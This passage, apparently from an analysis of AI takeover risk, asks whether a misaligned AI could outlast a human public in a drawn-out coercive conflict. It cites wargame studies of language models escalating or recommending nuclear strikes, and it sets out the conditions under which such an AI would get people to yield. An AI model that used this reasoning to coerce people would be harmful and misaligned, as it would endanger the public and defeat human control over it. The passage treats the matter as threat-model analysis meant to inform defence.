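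The same model often answered the same question differently. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Other experiments have found large effects from framing and even language:

| Experiment | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) | The scenario emphasised coercion | Escalation rose from 10.7% to 28.6% across eight models |
| *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) | Models reasoned in Japanese instead of English | Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often |

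An AI whose choices varied this much might not keep up steady pressure over a long campaign. But these experiments used general-purpose models with no lasting goal of their own, and a misaligned AI with a stable goal could be much steadier. Most of the experiments also tested one decision at a time, so they couldn't measure endurance.

Researchers have found that models escalate since at least 2024, when *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* reported that all five models tested did so to some degree. But escalating is different from outlasting an opponent, and might make that harder by provoking people into an all-out effort. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that simulated crises most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage. Those outcomes are closer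 to a war of endurance, but they don't show who would tire first.

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames with language models can expose failures but can't show that a system is safe to rely on. In an open-ended game, a model may both choose an action and determine its result. A simulated public would have the same weakness, because its support would fall when the model predicted that a real public's would. A proper test of endurance would need human participants who faced mounting losses and could yield at any point, and an AI that also lost something by continuing. Even then, losing money or points in an experiment would be a weak substitute for living through years of attacks.

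### When each side would last longer

An AI would have the best chance of outlasting a public if people could not disable it, saw no prospect of winning, and believed that a limited concession would end their losses. All three conditions would have to hold for a long time. Doubts about victory would not be enough to make people yield if they expected the AI to come back with a larger demand.

People would probably hold out longer if the AI openly demanded control over them, or anything that would let it take control later. They would have much more to lose by yielding than Americans had in Vietnam, and less reason to trust the other side's promises. Visible progress against the AI would also help, by giving them reason to expect success and shortening the time they had to endure.

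The outcome is hardest to predict when a demand looks small but would make the AI stronger. Experts might see the danger while much of the public saw only an easy way to stop the deaths. Leaders could also give in while most people were still willing to resist, either because they feared losing support later or because they could present the concession as minor. President Johnson changed course in Vietnam before most Americans had turned against the war.
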